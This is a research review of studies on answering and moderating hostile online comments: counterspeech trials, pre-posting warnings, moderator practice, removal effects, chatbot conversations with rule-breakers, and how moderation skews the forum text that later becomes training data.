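Matching is a partial remedy: researchers compare cases that look alike apart from the reply. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Lasser, Herderich and colleagues, 2025) used it on more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions over four years. Plain opinions without insults, even those not backed by facts, were followed by the least hate. However, matching can only account for differences that researchers measured, and they rarely measure the attacker's mood.

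### Replies assigned at random

Random assignment prevents the attacker's mood from influencing which reply arrives. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) tested counterspeech, which means answering hateful speech instead of removing it. They randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist tweets to get either no reply or a public reply from an account the researchers ran. The replies used one of three kinds of message: a statement that such language hurts the group in question, a reminder that friends and family could see the tweet, or a picture of an animal with a caption asking the user to stop tweeting.

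Only the appeal to empathy had a consistent effect. Users in that group were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet (0.21 standard deviations) and posted on average 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks (0.10 standard deviations). Both results are uncertain, because neither met the usual 0.05 standard after a correction for testing several outcomes (*p* = 0.053 for deletion and 0.112 for later tweets).

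In a larger trial, an overlapping team analysed 2,102 senders of xenophobic tweets (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*). Of those who got no reply, 5.1% deleted the tweet, compared with 6.6% of those who got a message of disapproval and 8.7% of those who got one of three messages about the targets' perspective. The difference between 5.1% and 8.7% was still significant after the correction, but the effect on later xenophobic posting was not significant. None of the three messages did significantly better than disapproval, so the trial is stronger evidence for replying than for any particular wording.

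Of everything in these trials, the senders' answers are closest to what an assistant would have to handle next. Of the 418 answers across all the messages, 13 were apologies, 180 repeated the hateful point or attacked the account that had replied, and 225 were neutral. *Echoes of Discord*, a 2025 study of how hateful posters react to replies, offers one possible reason for the hostile answers. Posters may feel that someone is trying to coerce them, and hold to their position more firmly.

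Some of the benefit may also have come from the audience's reaction. Tweets that received a perspective message got 0.9 likes on average, compared with 2.0 for those that received no reply, although the difference was not quite significant after the correction. Private chats with an assistant have no audience to give or withhold likes, so this effect would not carry over to them.

Small effects seem to be normal in this field. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) describe a 20-week campaign of video messages from Nigerian celebrities, involving 73,136 X users who had previously engaged with hate speech. The campaign reduced hateful content by 2.5% to 5.5%. The messages were preventive rather than replies, but the result suggests how large an effect to expect from a friendly message, whoever sends it.

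### What guides recommend and what anyone has tested

Advice on answering hostile people is much more plentiful than evidence. Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, sorted 25 strategies into five groups: defusing and distracting, engaging with the speaker's perspective, finding shared values, standing up for victims, and offering information. They interviewed practitioners and searched the literature for evidence on each one. Their conclusion was that there is "scant evidence" for any of them. These are some of the strategies that an assistant might plausibly use:

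| Strategy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Empathy for the people attacked | Two randomised trials: more deletions, little sign of lasting change |
| Disapproval | Randomised trial: smaller effect, not significant |
| Humour | Randomised trial: no consistent effect |
| Warning of consequences | Randomised trial: no consistent effect |
| Reminder of a norm | Experiment with a Reddit bot: less verbal aggression |
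| Restating and acknowledging the other person's view | Field experiment with AI-suggested wording: people felt more heard |
| Asking questions | Popular, rarely tested |
| Agreeing with part of what the person wrote | Recommended; the review found no research |
| Setting a boundary about dignity | Recommended; the review cites no test |
| Posting calming content, such as a breathing exercise | Recommended; effect on hostile posts unknown |

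Even the tested part of the list may rest on fewer experiments than it seems to, because Schirch and colleagues appear to describe the same Reddit bot experiment twice under different authors' names. The replier's identity can also matter. In another experiment they review, rebukes from automated accounts reduced racist slurs when the account appeared to belong to a white man with many followers. An assistant has no comparable standing among its user's peers.

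The randomised trials tested empathy for the victims of an attack, but an assistant attacked by a user who has lost a year of photographs would more naturally show empathy for that user. The experiment with AI-suggested wording is closer to this situation, but it concerned political arguments and measured whether people felt heard, not whether they stopped being hostile.

Setting a boundary was already the least supported of the five target behaviours in the developers' own documents, and it has no experimental support here either. Continuing with the original task isn't on the list of 25, and the nearest entry is an offer to work together on the problem the person has raised. The omission is understandable, since someone posting racist abuse rarely has a task they need help with, but it means that hardly any of this research tests the response developers most want.

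### Warning people before they post

ConvoWizard, the tool in Chang and colleagues' study, is meant to keep a well-meaning person from making things worse, rather than to answer a hostile one. It is a browser extension for ChangeMyView. When someone starts a reply, it runs the CRAFT forecaster on the thread and shows a red warning if the estimated risk of incivility is above 0.55. It also re-estimates the risk every five seconds with the unfinished draft included, so people can watch the colour change as they reword a sentence.

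After a month with the extension, 47 people completed a survey, and 54% of those who answered the question said it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. Fourteen people then finished a two-month experiment in which the extension randomly switched its warnings on or off for each post they replied to. The researchers compared 334 pairs of drafts, each pair by the same person at the same level of risk. In tense threads, people spent 190 seconds on a draft with the warning and 174 without it. With the warning, questions rose from 15.3% to 20.4% of sentences, and the share of comments classed as formal by a formula based on parts of speech rose from 81.8% to 87.1%. None of these measures changed significantly in threads that were already calm.

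As people wrote, a draft's estimated risk tended to rise slightly without the warning and fall slightly with it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants could see the same score that the researchers used to judge them. One kept rewording a reply "until it stopped showing up orange". Another avoided the word "you" because it seemed to raise the score. Such edits may lower CRAFT's score without making a comment kinder.

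The participants also noticed CRAFT's tendency to raise false alarms. 62% called these a common problem, while 34% said the same of missed tension. One participant said the tool's reply warnings changed so often that they stopped paying much attention to them, probably even when the warnings would have helped.

The participants had volunteered for a study about civility, so they were probably already more careful than most forum members. The measurements also ended when the comment was posted, so Chang and colleagues did not test whether the extra questions and more formal tone made the other person calmer.

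## What do moderators do, and does it change how people behave?

ConvoWizard is meant to influence the person typing, whereas moderators can act on the thread itself. The moderator of the home-server forum could have done so at almost any point.

| Moderator intervention | When | On the home-server forum |
|---|---|---|
| Rules shown in advance | Before anyone writes | A pinned comment asks people not to insult helpers |
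| Pre-screening | Between writing and publication | A moderator reads every comment before it appears |
| Early step into a tense thread | After the crack about the manual | A moderator repeats the fix and asks people to stick to the script |
| Hiding | After the insult | The insult stays up, but readers have to click to see it |
| Removal | After the insult | A moderator takes the insult down, with or without giving a reason |
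| Locking | After the insult | A moderator closes the thread to new replies |
| Block or ban | After the insult, usually not the first | The asker can't post for a day, or ever again |

Pre-screening is rare because it takes so much work. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (Schluger, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports that even with software to help, the *New York Times* accepted comments only on its top stories and only for eight hours on weekdays.

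The only moderator actions an assistant could copy are the early step and the reminder of a rule, because moderators do both by talking to the people involved. Researchers have tested rule reminders in large experiments, but most of what they know about early steps comes from interviews.

### Stepping in early

Schluger and colleagues interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators who moderate talk pages. Wikipedia doesn't allow administrators to punish anyone before an offence, so until then they can only talk to people. Some join the discussion as ordinary participants and steer it back to the article. Others leave a single polite comment that answers each side's concerns, or remind everyone to write about the content and not each other. Reminders can be reused in every thread and, unlike joining in, don't require knowledge of the subject or a willingness to stay in the discussion.

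Intervening early can backfire. One administrator now does it much less than before, because people assume that an administrator who turns up uninvited is preparing to sanction them. Instead, the administrator sometimes writes privately to someone they know. Most assistants can't punish anyone, so they should have less of this problem, but one that can end a chat might make people expect a sanction if it mentions that power too soon.

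All nine administrators thought they could sometimes predict trouble. Four were confident they could do so anywhere on Wikipedia, four thought they could only in particular settings and weren't very certain, and one thought they could only on a handful of topics among people they knew. They often don't stay to find out whether they were right, and one admitted to having missed a blowup.

The researchers also showed the administrators a prototype that ranked live conversations by CRAFT's estimate of their risk of derailing. The estimates mostly matched the administrators' intuitions. One administrator, however, thought the score for a tense thread was too high because the angry person would probably just leave. The derailment datasets would count such a thread as civil, even though Wikipedia would have lost an editor.

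The administrators try to go easier on people who lash out after being provoked by "civil POV pushing". Wikipedians use this term for following every rule of politeness while pressing the same point of view until others lose their temper. The administrators also hesitate to block experienced editors, who write much of the encyclopedia. Several saw speaking to an editor early as a way to avoid choosing between tolerating abuse and losing a valuable contributor.

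Open-source software projects are closer to the home-server case. *Nip it in the Bud* (Hsieh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 14 maintainers and moderators from ten projects. They described punishments such as bans and locked threads, but also a lot of conversation. One moderator handles disputes between contributors by talking to each side separately and trying to get each to see the other's view. More often than not, the cause is a misunderstanding.

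In one large project, moderators must ask a member to edit or delete a hurtful comment before removing it themselves, though they don't extend this courtesy to outsiders. Members usually regret the comment and comply, but a request can fail because of its wording. When one moderator asked people to "please consider" changing a comment, some considered it and declined. If someone had persuaded the helper on the home-server forum to cut the line about page one before the asker read it, the insult might never have come, and the surviving thread would show no sign of the intervention.

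One maintainer considers polite admonishment the most effective response to bad behaviour. The person usually apologises or goes quiet, and onlookers add hearts and thumbs-up. But explaining patiently is tiring, and the maintainer admits to being "hostile back" on some days. That also works, but it makes the maintainer look like a jerk. Training data made from this maintainer's comments would include both styles, each apparently followed by silence.

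The admonishment is also partly meant for onlookers. The maintainer would rather lose a contributor for good than let others see toxic behaviour go unchallenged. That priority is sensible in public, but an assistant that loses its user has failed at the task.

The interviews are good evidence of what moderators do, but they only weakly support claims about its effects, because none of these practitioners measured their results and people tend to remember the interventions that worked.

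### Rules shown before anyone writes

The evidence on rule reminders is better. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a 29-day experiment in 2016 with the moderators of r/science, a subreddit with 13.5 million subscribers. Threads were chosen at random to have the rules pinned at the top, and the moderators arranged not to know which ones had been chosen. The experiment covered 2,190 posts, with 18,264 comments from people who had never commented there before.

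When the rules were displayed, a newcomer's comment was 8 percentage points more likely to follow them. Newcomers also wrote 70% more comments, which goes against the worry that strict rules scare people off.

Pinning the rules may have given moderators more work, because the increase in newcomers' comments could outweigh the drop in the removal rate. In the month before the experiment, moderators had removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. If that was also the rate in threads without the rules, 100 newcomer comments would have led to 52 removals. With the rules pinned, there would be 170 comments and a removal rate of 44%, so about 75 removals. Acceptable comments would also roughly double, from 48 to 95. Matias acknowledges that total removals may have risen.

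It's also unclear whether anyone behaved differently. The software could track only people who commented, so the rules may have attracted more careful commenters without changing how any individual behaved. The study counted removals for any reason, so it can't isolate those for insults.

Reddit has since tried showing people rules while they write. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 97,616 users in 33 subreddits. Some users, chosen at random, got a tool that checks a draft against the moderators' rules and can block it until it complies. They submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. Automatic removals fell by 34.9% and reports from other users by 9.4%. The number of posts that human moderators removed didn't change significantly.

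Part of the drop in automatic removals must come from the tool catching the same mistakes earlier. Most of the rules were also ones that a text pattern can check, such as requiring a title to end with a question mark. This version couldn't enforce "Be kind", but the researchers suggest that language models might one day do so.

General appeals to civility have done worse. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of seven messages, or none, as they entered a simulated newsfeed. The messages included appeals to social norms, empathy and reputation, and one meant to cool negative emotions. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. The r/science announcement may have worked better because it described what moderators would remove from that thread, but the two experiments differ in so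 many ways that this is a guess.

### Why people seem to improve after a removal

On ChangeMyView, a removal is also a formal warning. The moderator usually replies publicly to give the reason and explain how to appeal. A third removal within six months brings a temporary ban.

People behave better after moderators remove one of their comments. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) first looked at 2,752 removals, comparing the ten comments people wrote before the removed comment with the ten they wrote after the removal. People broke fewer rules and swore less after the removal. They also posted more often, got more votes and won more "deltas", the badges that ChangeMyView members award to people who persuade them to change their minds.

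These people's rule-breaking had been rising before the removed comment, which suggests that many of them wrote it at the peak of a bad mood that would have passed anyway. Someone who has just called a stranger an idiot may also realise that they went too far, with or without a moderator's help. In a before-and-after comparison, all of this looks like an effect of the removal, so the comparison doesn't prove that removals reform people.

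Srinivasan and colleagues avoided the problem with what they call a "delayed feedback" design, which relies on the delay between a comment and its removal. About 40% of removals came more than two hours after the comment, and some people kept posting in the meantime. The researchers compared the last comment each of these people wrote before the removal with the first one they wrote after it.

Time still passes between those two comments, and tempers may cool. So the researchers matched each person with someone whose own offending comment stayed up slightly longer. Suppose a moderator removes one user's comment after two hours and a second user's after three. The second user's comments just before and just after the two-hour mark show how people change when nobody has yet done anything. The estimated effect of the removal is

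(*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the rates of rule-breaking before and after the removal among people like the first user, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the rates at the same times among people like the second. If the rate falls from 20% to 12% in the first group and from 20% to 18% in the second, the removal gets credit for 6 points of the fall, not 8. (These figures are invented.)

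The researchers found 1,139 matched pairs who had kept posting in the thread with the offending comment, and 775 who had posted elsewhere on ChangeMyView. In both sets, removal reduced rule-breaking in the next comment but had no significant effect on swearing. There was no convincing evidence that people argued more successfully, earned more votes or put in more effort. For example, people's comments in the original thread got longer after a removal, but so did those of the matched users. The design can't measure how often people post.

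Even the one positive result may be partly an artefact of how rule-breaking is measured. A comment counts as rule-breaking if a moderator eventually removes it. A moderator who arrives to deal with one comment may also remove everything else the person has written in the thread so far, while a comment posted an hour later gets less scrutiny. Rule-breaking would then appear to fall only because moderators checked later comments less closely. This explanation is less plausible for comments in other threads, where the rate also fell.

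The result also covers only one comment per person, and only people who stayed and were active enough to post in the gap. People were somewhat more likely to leave ChangeMyView after a removal than after an ordinary comment. Srinivasan and colleagues call the study exploratory and note that ChangeMyView is unusually well moderated, so a removal there may seem fairer than it would elsewhere.

### Removal compared with hiding

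Software often moderates within seconds, which leaves no delay for researchers to study. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) instead used the thresholds at which Facebook's software acts on a comment. Facebook's owner, Meta, employed one of the three researchers. The software scores each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, it hides the comment, and people see it only if they change a setting. Above a higher threshold, it removes the comment and warns the person who wrote it.

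A comment that scores just above the higher threshold is probably no worse than one just below it, yet Facebook is much more likely to remove it. Comparing the two is close to an experiment, known as a regression discontinuity design. Because other systems and user reports also affect what gets removed, the researchers divide one jump by another:

effect of removal = (jump in the outcome at the threshold) / (jump in the probability of removal)

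If threads just above the threshold went on to have an average of 0.4 fewer rule-breaking comments than threads just below it, and the probability of removal was 50 percentage points higher, a removal would prevent an average of 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, rule-breaking comments.

The study covered 412 million comments by US adults in the summer of 2022. The table shows the main effects, with an asterisk marking statistically significant results. "Violations" are later comments that Facebook hid or removed, and "short threads" had at most 20 comments beforehand.

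| Outcome | Effect of removal | Effect of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments, short threads | −13.2* | +0.7 |
| Later violations, short threads | −0.95* | +0.02 |
| First-time offender's posts and comments, 7 days | −4.6* | −0.6 |
| First-time offender's posts and comments, 28 days | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| First-time offender's violations, 7 days | −0.12* | +0.01 |
| First-time offender's violations, 28 days | −0.19* | +0.03 |

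These effects are large relative to the averages for short threads just below the removal threshold, which went on to get 27.7 further comments and 1.5 violations. Most of the drop in violations remained when the researchers excluded the person whose comment was removed, so other people behaved differently too. Removal had no significant effect in longer threads, perhaps because a single comment is harder to notice among so many.

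But removal also roughly halved the rest of the conversation. At the old rate of 1.5 violations per 27.7 comments, a thread with 13.2 fewer comments would have had about 0.7 fewer violations anyway. By this rough calculation, around three quarters of the improvement could come from people writing less. Less conversation is a reasonable outcome for a thread full of threats but would be a poor one for the owner of the lost photographs, and it doesn't clearly count as de-escalation.

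The results for individuals are more encouraging. Four weeks after a first removal, people appeared to be posting at close to their usual rate but were still committing fewer violations. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, had 0.28 fewer violations over the same period.

Hiding comments had no measurable effect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that they could test it only on comments near the threshold, and that it may still spare readers some unpleasantness. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning, 2026) reports a similar result from two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, with 200,000 users in all. The first filter cut views of offensive comments by only 12%, which might have been too little to matter, but the second cut them by 95%. Neither changed how often people visited, what they read or what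 they posted.

The warning may explain much of the difference, because Facebook tells people when it removes their comment, while someone whose comment is hidden may never notice. If so, telling people they broke a rule is part of what changes their behaviour, and an assistant can do that too. But the warning can't explain why other people in the thread also behaved better, and nobody in these studies sent a warning without removing the comment.

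Some open-source maintainers have a different reason for preferring hiding comments to removing them. GitHub now leaves a public notice when a maintainer removes a comment, which invites complaints of censorship. One maintainer told Hsieh and colleagues that hiding is the lesser evil because people can still open the comment and see that nobody is covering anything up.

### Explanations and bans

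Telling people why their post was removed seems to help. Jhaver and colleagues found that Reddit users who received an explanation were less likely to have another post removed, but that poor explanations from bots caused resentment, according to a summary by Hsieh and colleagues. In their study of draft checking, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues review the same line of research and add that people are more likely to post again if they think the removal was fair. Public explanations may also teach bystanders the rules.

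Little of this concerns hostility. *Who, Why, and How*, a 2026 study of how people behave after Reddit removes their posts, sorts the stated reasons by keyword. It counts 87,123 posts removed because the author had too little "karma" (Reddit's running total of votes), 37,972 because the author wasn't verified, and 24,266 because the account was new. A model can't learn how to speak to an angry person from an explanation that the author's account is too new, however clear that explanation is.

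Bans are the bluntest tool, and their results vary most. In 2020 Reddit shut down a large number of toxic communities at once. According to *The Great Ban* (2024), 15.6% of their core users then left Reddit, and the 13,963 who stayed became 6.57% less toxic on average. Individual changes varied widely, and users differed more in toxicity after the ban than before it. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) describes a small group who reacted to the ban by posting highly toxic comments.

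An earlier round of Reddit bans, in 2015, looked more successful. Srinivasan and colleagues recount that people from the banned communities who stayed on the site cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. On Wikipedia, by contrast, people who had served a temporary block were more likely to break the rules again. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without the punishment, and Wikipedia's administrators may well have blocked the people most likely to reoffend.

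### Talking to people after a removal

Volunteer moderators rarely have long conversations with rule-breakers, because few have the time or emotional energy for them. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used chatbots instead. They approached the moderators of 58 subreddits and worked with seven, including r/aww, r/futurology and r/india. The seven subreddits had between 464,000 and 37 million members. The researchers invited people whose removed comments had scored as highly toxic on Perspective. The invitation made it clear that they would be talking to a chatbot, and nobody was paid.

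Of 7,393 people, 893 (12%) agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation. The experiment ran in two waves between August 2023 and April 2024.

In the first wave, the invitation mentioned the removed comment, and the chatbot began by asking why the person had written it. One version tried to explain what was wrong with the comment, another told stories to illustrate the point, and a third appealed to the subreddit's norms. Many people got defensive and found the chatbots condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

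For the second wave, the researchers made the chatbots more casual and moved the focus away from the removed comment. One version asked what makes an online conversation productive, and the other asked about something the person had done online that they weren't proud of.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
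| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

Across both waves, 21% of conversations contained some hostility and 21% some self-reflection. The gentler opening may have worked better, but the researchers changed the invitation, the opening question and the chatbots' manner all at once, and some later participants also got a newer model. The vaguer invitation attracted less than half the share of people that the other did, and those who accepted may have been more agreeable to begin with.

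Most of the 553 conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side over about 21 minutes, but some went surprisingly deep. One person said they had grown up believing that anyone who doesn't push back is losing. Another defended a comment by describing how disgusting the other man had been, but after the chatbot suggested some alternatives, they admitted they shouldn't have said it. People often justified themselves and admitted fault in the same conversation, so an assistant shouldn't treat a user's first angry defence as their final position.

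The chatbots never responded to abuse with anger. Some people who had come to provoke them changed their attitude, but many others got bored and left. This part of the study is the closest to an assistant's own situation, and it shows that even models from 2023 could respond calmly to angry people. Calm replies weren't enough to keep many of them talking, but these users also had no task, such as fixing a broken script, that might have given them a reason to stay.

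The chatbot had no detectable effect on how people behaved over the following four weeks. The researchers measured how many comments people posted, the comments' average toxicity, the share that were toxic and whether moderators removed more of them. In the second wave, they also checked for suspended accounts. No version of the chatbot differed significantly from the control group on any measure, and neither did the versions combined.

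Foote and colleagues offer several explanations. People may have said what they thought the researchers or the chatbot wanted to hear. They may have meant it but failed to follow through, which is plausible because many already knew their behaviour was wrong. They may have become kinder in ways a toxicity score can't detect. Or the chatbots may have led some people to behave better and annoyed others into behaving worse, but the researchers found little sign of this, since neither a reflective nor a hostile conversation predicted any change.

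The explanation they find most compelling is that the chatbots' reflective conversations tended to be with people who rarely posted anything toxic and so had little room to improve. People who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to have a hostile conversation.

The experiment could also have missed a small effect, so it is stronger evidence against a large change in behaviour than against a modest one. If the 340 or so participants without a conversation were all controls, a simple comparison between them and everyone else would reliably detect only differences of about 0.19 standard deviations or more. In Hangartner and colleagues' Twitter experiment, the effect of empathetic replies on later xenophobic tweets was only about half that size.

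The experiment also used models that OpenAI has long since replaced, GPT-3.5 for early participants and GPT-4 for later ones. The researchers had to rewrite their prompts repeatedly because the chatbots kept drifting towards the same style, and the complaints about condescension suggest it was a lecturing one. A current model could probably converse more naturally and adapt better to the person. It is less certain that this would change anyone's behaviour, because even the people who had good conversations in this experiment went on posting much as before.

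## What is missing from the forum text that survives?

After a moderator removes "you idiot" from the home-server thread, later readers can't see the insult, and a company's scraper can't collect it. The advice about the backup script is still there, perhaps followed by a patient reply to a deleted comment. This is a survivorship effect, a distortion that arises because later readers can observe only the text, users and communities that lasted.

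A comment can be lost at many points before it reaches a training set. Its author may decide not to post it or may delete it later, a moderator may remove it, Reddit may ban the whole community, or a developer may filter it out. Each of these losses can distort the record of de-escalation by removing more hostile text than calm text and by separating an insult from the reply to it.

### What moderators take out

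When a moderator removes a Reddit comment, Reddit replaces the text with the word "removed" and discards everything else about it except an identification number. Anyone who wants to study removed comments has to copy them beforehand. In *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) describe a program that recorded public comments as people posted them, from May 2016 to March 2017, and checked each one again 24 hours later. If "removed" had replaced the text, the researchers retrieved the original from their own copy. They collected 4,605,947 removed comments this way.

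The removed comments made up between 0.3% and 1.5% of all comments posted on Reddit in those ten months. This estimate is based on daily volumes from *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), which describes an archive that many Reddit researchers use. The paper reports more than a million comments a day after August 2013 and about five million a day by April 2019. The true share was a little higher, because the program missed comments that moderators removed after the first day, and probably also those that bots took down within seconds.

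The researchers then looked for comments that nearly every community would reject. They took the 100 subreddits with the most removals, trained a classifier on each one's removals, and picked out comments that at least 85 of the classifiers would have removed. These included personal attacks, name-calling, racist and homophobic slurs, pornographic links and abuse of moderators. They also included opinions about Donald Trump, favourable or unfavourable depending on the subreddit.

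Moderators across Reddit object to insults like the one in the home-server thread, but most of the comments they remove are not offensive. For *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023), Ye, Sikka and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits over three weeks and checked after a week which ones had been removed. They read 1,238 of the comments by hand and found that about 72% of the removed ones were not offensive. For example, moderators of the subreddit for the Halo video games removed a comment about being disappointed with a Halo console. Classifiers trained to spot offensive language rated 82% of all the removed comments as inoffensive.

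| Language | Subreddits | Share of comments removed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 48 | 1.8% |
| German | 3 | 0.86% |
| Spanish | 2 | 0.66% |
| French | 3 | 0.23% |

The choice of subreddits could easily account for the whole difference between languages. Outside English, each rate comes from two or three communities, and rates for single communities in the sample ranged from zero to 21.74%. The difference is therefore not good evidence that French speakers are politer or that their moderators are more relaxed.

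The same study allows a rough estimate of how much offensive text moderators catch. In the hand-read sample, about 28% of the removed comments and about 20% of those left up were offensive. At the English removal rate, moderators would remove 180 of every 10,000 comments, and about 51 of those would be offensive. About 1,950 of the remaining 9,820 would also be offensive, so moderators would catch roughly 2.5% of the offensive comments.

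This is only an estimate. The hand-read sample drew about equally on four languages, and "offensive" covers much more than personal attacks on other members. Moderators surely remove a larger share of outright insults. Even so, a lot of rude text evidently stays up on Reddit, so even a scrape made long after posting will include plenty of it.

### How removal changes the replies that are left

Removal could still distort the record badly wherever moderators concentrate on hostile replies. Take an invented set of 1,000 replies to insults, 300 of them calm and 700 hostile. Moderators remove 60% of the hostile replies and none of the calm ones, which leaves 280 hostile and 300 calm. The share of calm replies has risen from 30% to 52%, although nobody has behaved any better. In general, the share of calm replies among those that survive is

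*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*))

where *c* is their share to begin with and *r* is the share of hostile replies that moderators remove.

Moderators would presumably also remove many of the original insults. If they removed a random half, 150 of the 300 calm replies would lose the insult that explains them. A reply such as "Happy to keep helping, but please leave out the name-calling" is a good boundary when it follows an insult. With the insult gone, it follows a reasonable question about a backup script and looks like scolding for no reason. A model trained on the thread would learn to predict scolding after a reasonable question.

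Moderators don't remove insults at random, though. Suppose half of the 1,000 insults are severe and half are mild, and that only 100 of the 300 calm replies answer severe insults, because people find it harder to stay calm after those. Moderators remove 80% of the severe insults and 20% of the mild ones, which is still half of all insults. The table counts the exchanges in which both the insult and the reply survive. All the figures are invented.

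| | As posted | Insults removed at random | Worst insults removed most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with a calm reply | 300 | 150 | 180 |
| … of which after a severe insult | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Exchanges with a hostile reply | 700 | 140 | 128 |
| Calm share of complete exchanges | 30% | 52% | 58% |

When moderators target the worst insults, 180 calm replies still appear with the insult they answered, compared with 150 when moderators don't, because most calm replies answered mild insults. But examples of someone staying calm under severe abuse fall from 100 to 20. A developer who collected the 180 exchanges would have a decent number of replies to mild insults like "did you even read my post" but very few to severe abuse.

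The 60% removal rate is the least well-supported number in the example. If moderators removed only 2.5% of hostile replies, the rate estimated for offensive comments on Reddit, the share of calm replies would rise from 30% to just 30.5%. Raising it to 40% would require removing about 36% of hostile replies. A strict community may well remove that share of personal attacks, but nothing in the multilingual sample suggests that Reddit's moderators generally do. Across a large scrape of many communities, removal alone probably makes people look only slightly calmer than they were.

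The loss of context may be the more serious problem. Of the 4.6 million comments that Chandrasekharan and Gilbert captured, 1,051,623 (23%) were replies to other removed comments. Moderators had told the researchers that removing a comment sometimes automatically removes all its replies, whether or not they broke a rule. The researchers therefore discarded these replies, which was sensible in a study of rule-breaking. But the replies were people's responses to someone who had just broken a rule. Many must have been insults in return and some were presumably calm, though the proportions can't be determined from the count.

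In the invented example, automatic removal would delete the 120 calm replies along with the insults they answered. That might even be better for training than keeping replies that set a boundary for no visible reason, but it would also remove all evidence that 120 people stayed calm when insulted.

It is also hard to repair the threads using the published collection of removed comments. To protect people's privacy, the researchers did not link the comments to their authors or subreddits, so a removed insult is hard to match with the reply it received.

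### Deletions, suspensions and bans

Posts also disappear when users delete them or platforms suspend the accounts that wrote them. Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, measured both kinds of loss on Twitter by comparing tweets recorded as they appeared with those still available later. The main sample was 3.48 million tweets, collected at random at a rate of 10,000 a day for nearly all of 2020. By October 2021, only 61% of them were still available.

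The share of tweets that survived depended heavily on the topic. For the iPhone, 70% of tweets were still available, but for QAnon, the American conspiracy theory, only 15% were, because Twitter had suspended about 70,000 accounts that promoted it. Across the collections for which Twitter gave reasons, 54% of the missing tweets came from suspended accounts, 34% had been deleted by their authors, and 10% came from accounts that their owners had made private.

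The surviving tweets were usually only a little politer than the original collections. Elmas used the Perspective classifier to find hate speech, defined fairly broadly to include insults and profanity. The share of hate speech fell in almost every collection, with the largest drop from 17.5% to 13.2%, but it rose by 5.4 percentage points in the QAnon collection. A suspension removes everything a person wrote, including the pleasant parts. QAnon's promoters may have been cheerful about it while their critics were angry, which would explain the rise.

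The bigger change was in whose tweets remained. On a scale from −5 for Democratic to +5 for Republican leanings, the average author in the random sample scored 0.15 originally and −0.23 among the tweets that survived. Among tweets about immigration, 66% of those portraying immigrants as victims survived, compared with 46% of those portraying them as threats. In the conspiracy collections, the missing tweets tended to support the theory and the remaining ones to criticise it. Training data drawn from the remaining tweets would therefore contain many rebuttals but few of the posts they rebutted.

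The loss was more selective for uncontroversial topics like the iPhone than for controversial ones like QAnon. About 69% of all the iPhone tweets survived, but only 56% of the hateful ones. Where few people are suspended for their politics, ordinary moderation and users deleting posts they regret may account for more of the loss. A forum about home servers is probably closer to the iPhone case.

When people delete their own comments, it can be a sign that de-escalation worked. Deletion was the clearest effect of empathetic replies in the Twitter experiments, and some open-source moderators ask commenters to delete their own comments before removing anything themselves. Text scraped afterwards contains only the reply, or neither comment. If the insulted person had replied just as angrily and nobody had backed down, both comments would be more likely to have stayed up. Self-deletion could therefore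 hide recoveries in particular, though none of these studies measured how often it does.

Deleting an account has a different effect on Reddit than on Twitter, because the person's comments can stay up under the name "[deleted]". *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018), a survey of research on the site, reports that these comments make up around 25% of the data, citing earlier work by Gaffney and Matias. The text is intact, but a reader can no longer be sure who is answering whom. Suppose the helper and the asker in the home-server thread have both deleted their accounts. A calm comment below the insult might come from the insulted helper, from a passer-by who has also left, or from the asker, who has cooled off. An assistant needs to learn from the helper's calm reply, and the name was the easiest way to identify it.

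Bans remove whole communities. In June 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits, including r/The_Donald, a large pro-Trump forum whose visibility it had already restricted. About 16% of the core users affected then left the site. In *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024), Tessa, Cima and colleagues tried to predict who would leave, using 13.8 million posts by 16,540 users. Their best model scored 0.914 on a measure that amounts here to the share of correct predictions, only somewhat better than the 0.84 or so expected from predicting that everyone would stay. This suggests that the users who left were not a random selection. Their activity before the ban was the most useful predictor, and their earlier toxicity also helped.

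### What never reaches the public page

Most members of online communities read without posting. Some have nothing to add, or find that somebody has already made their point. Others have something to say but keep it to themselves, so no archive records it. For *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) asked such members directly. The title refers to a theory that people who think they are in a minority keep quiet, which makes their view look rarer and silences more of them.

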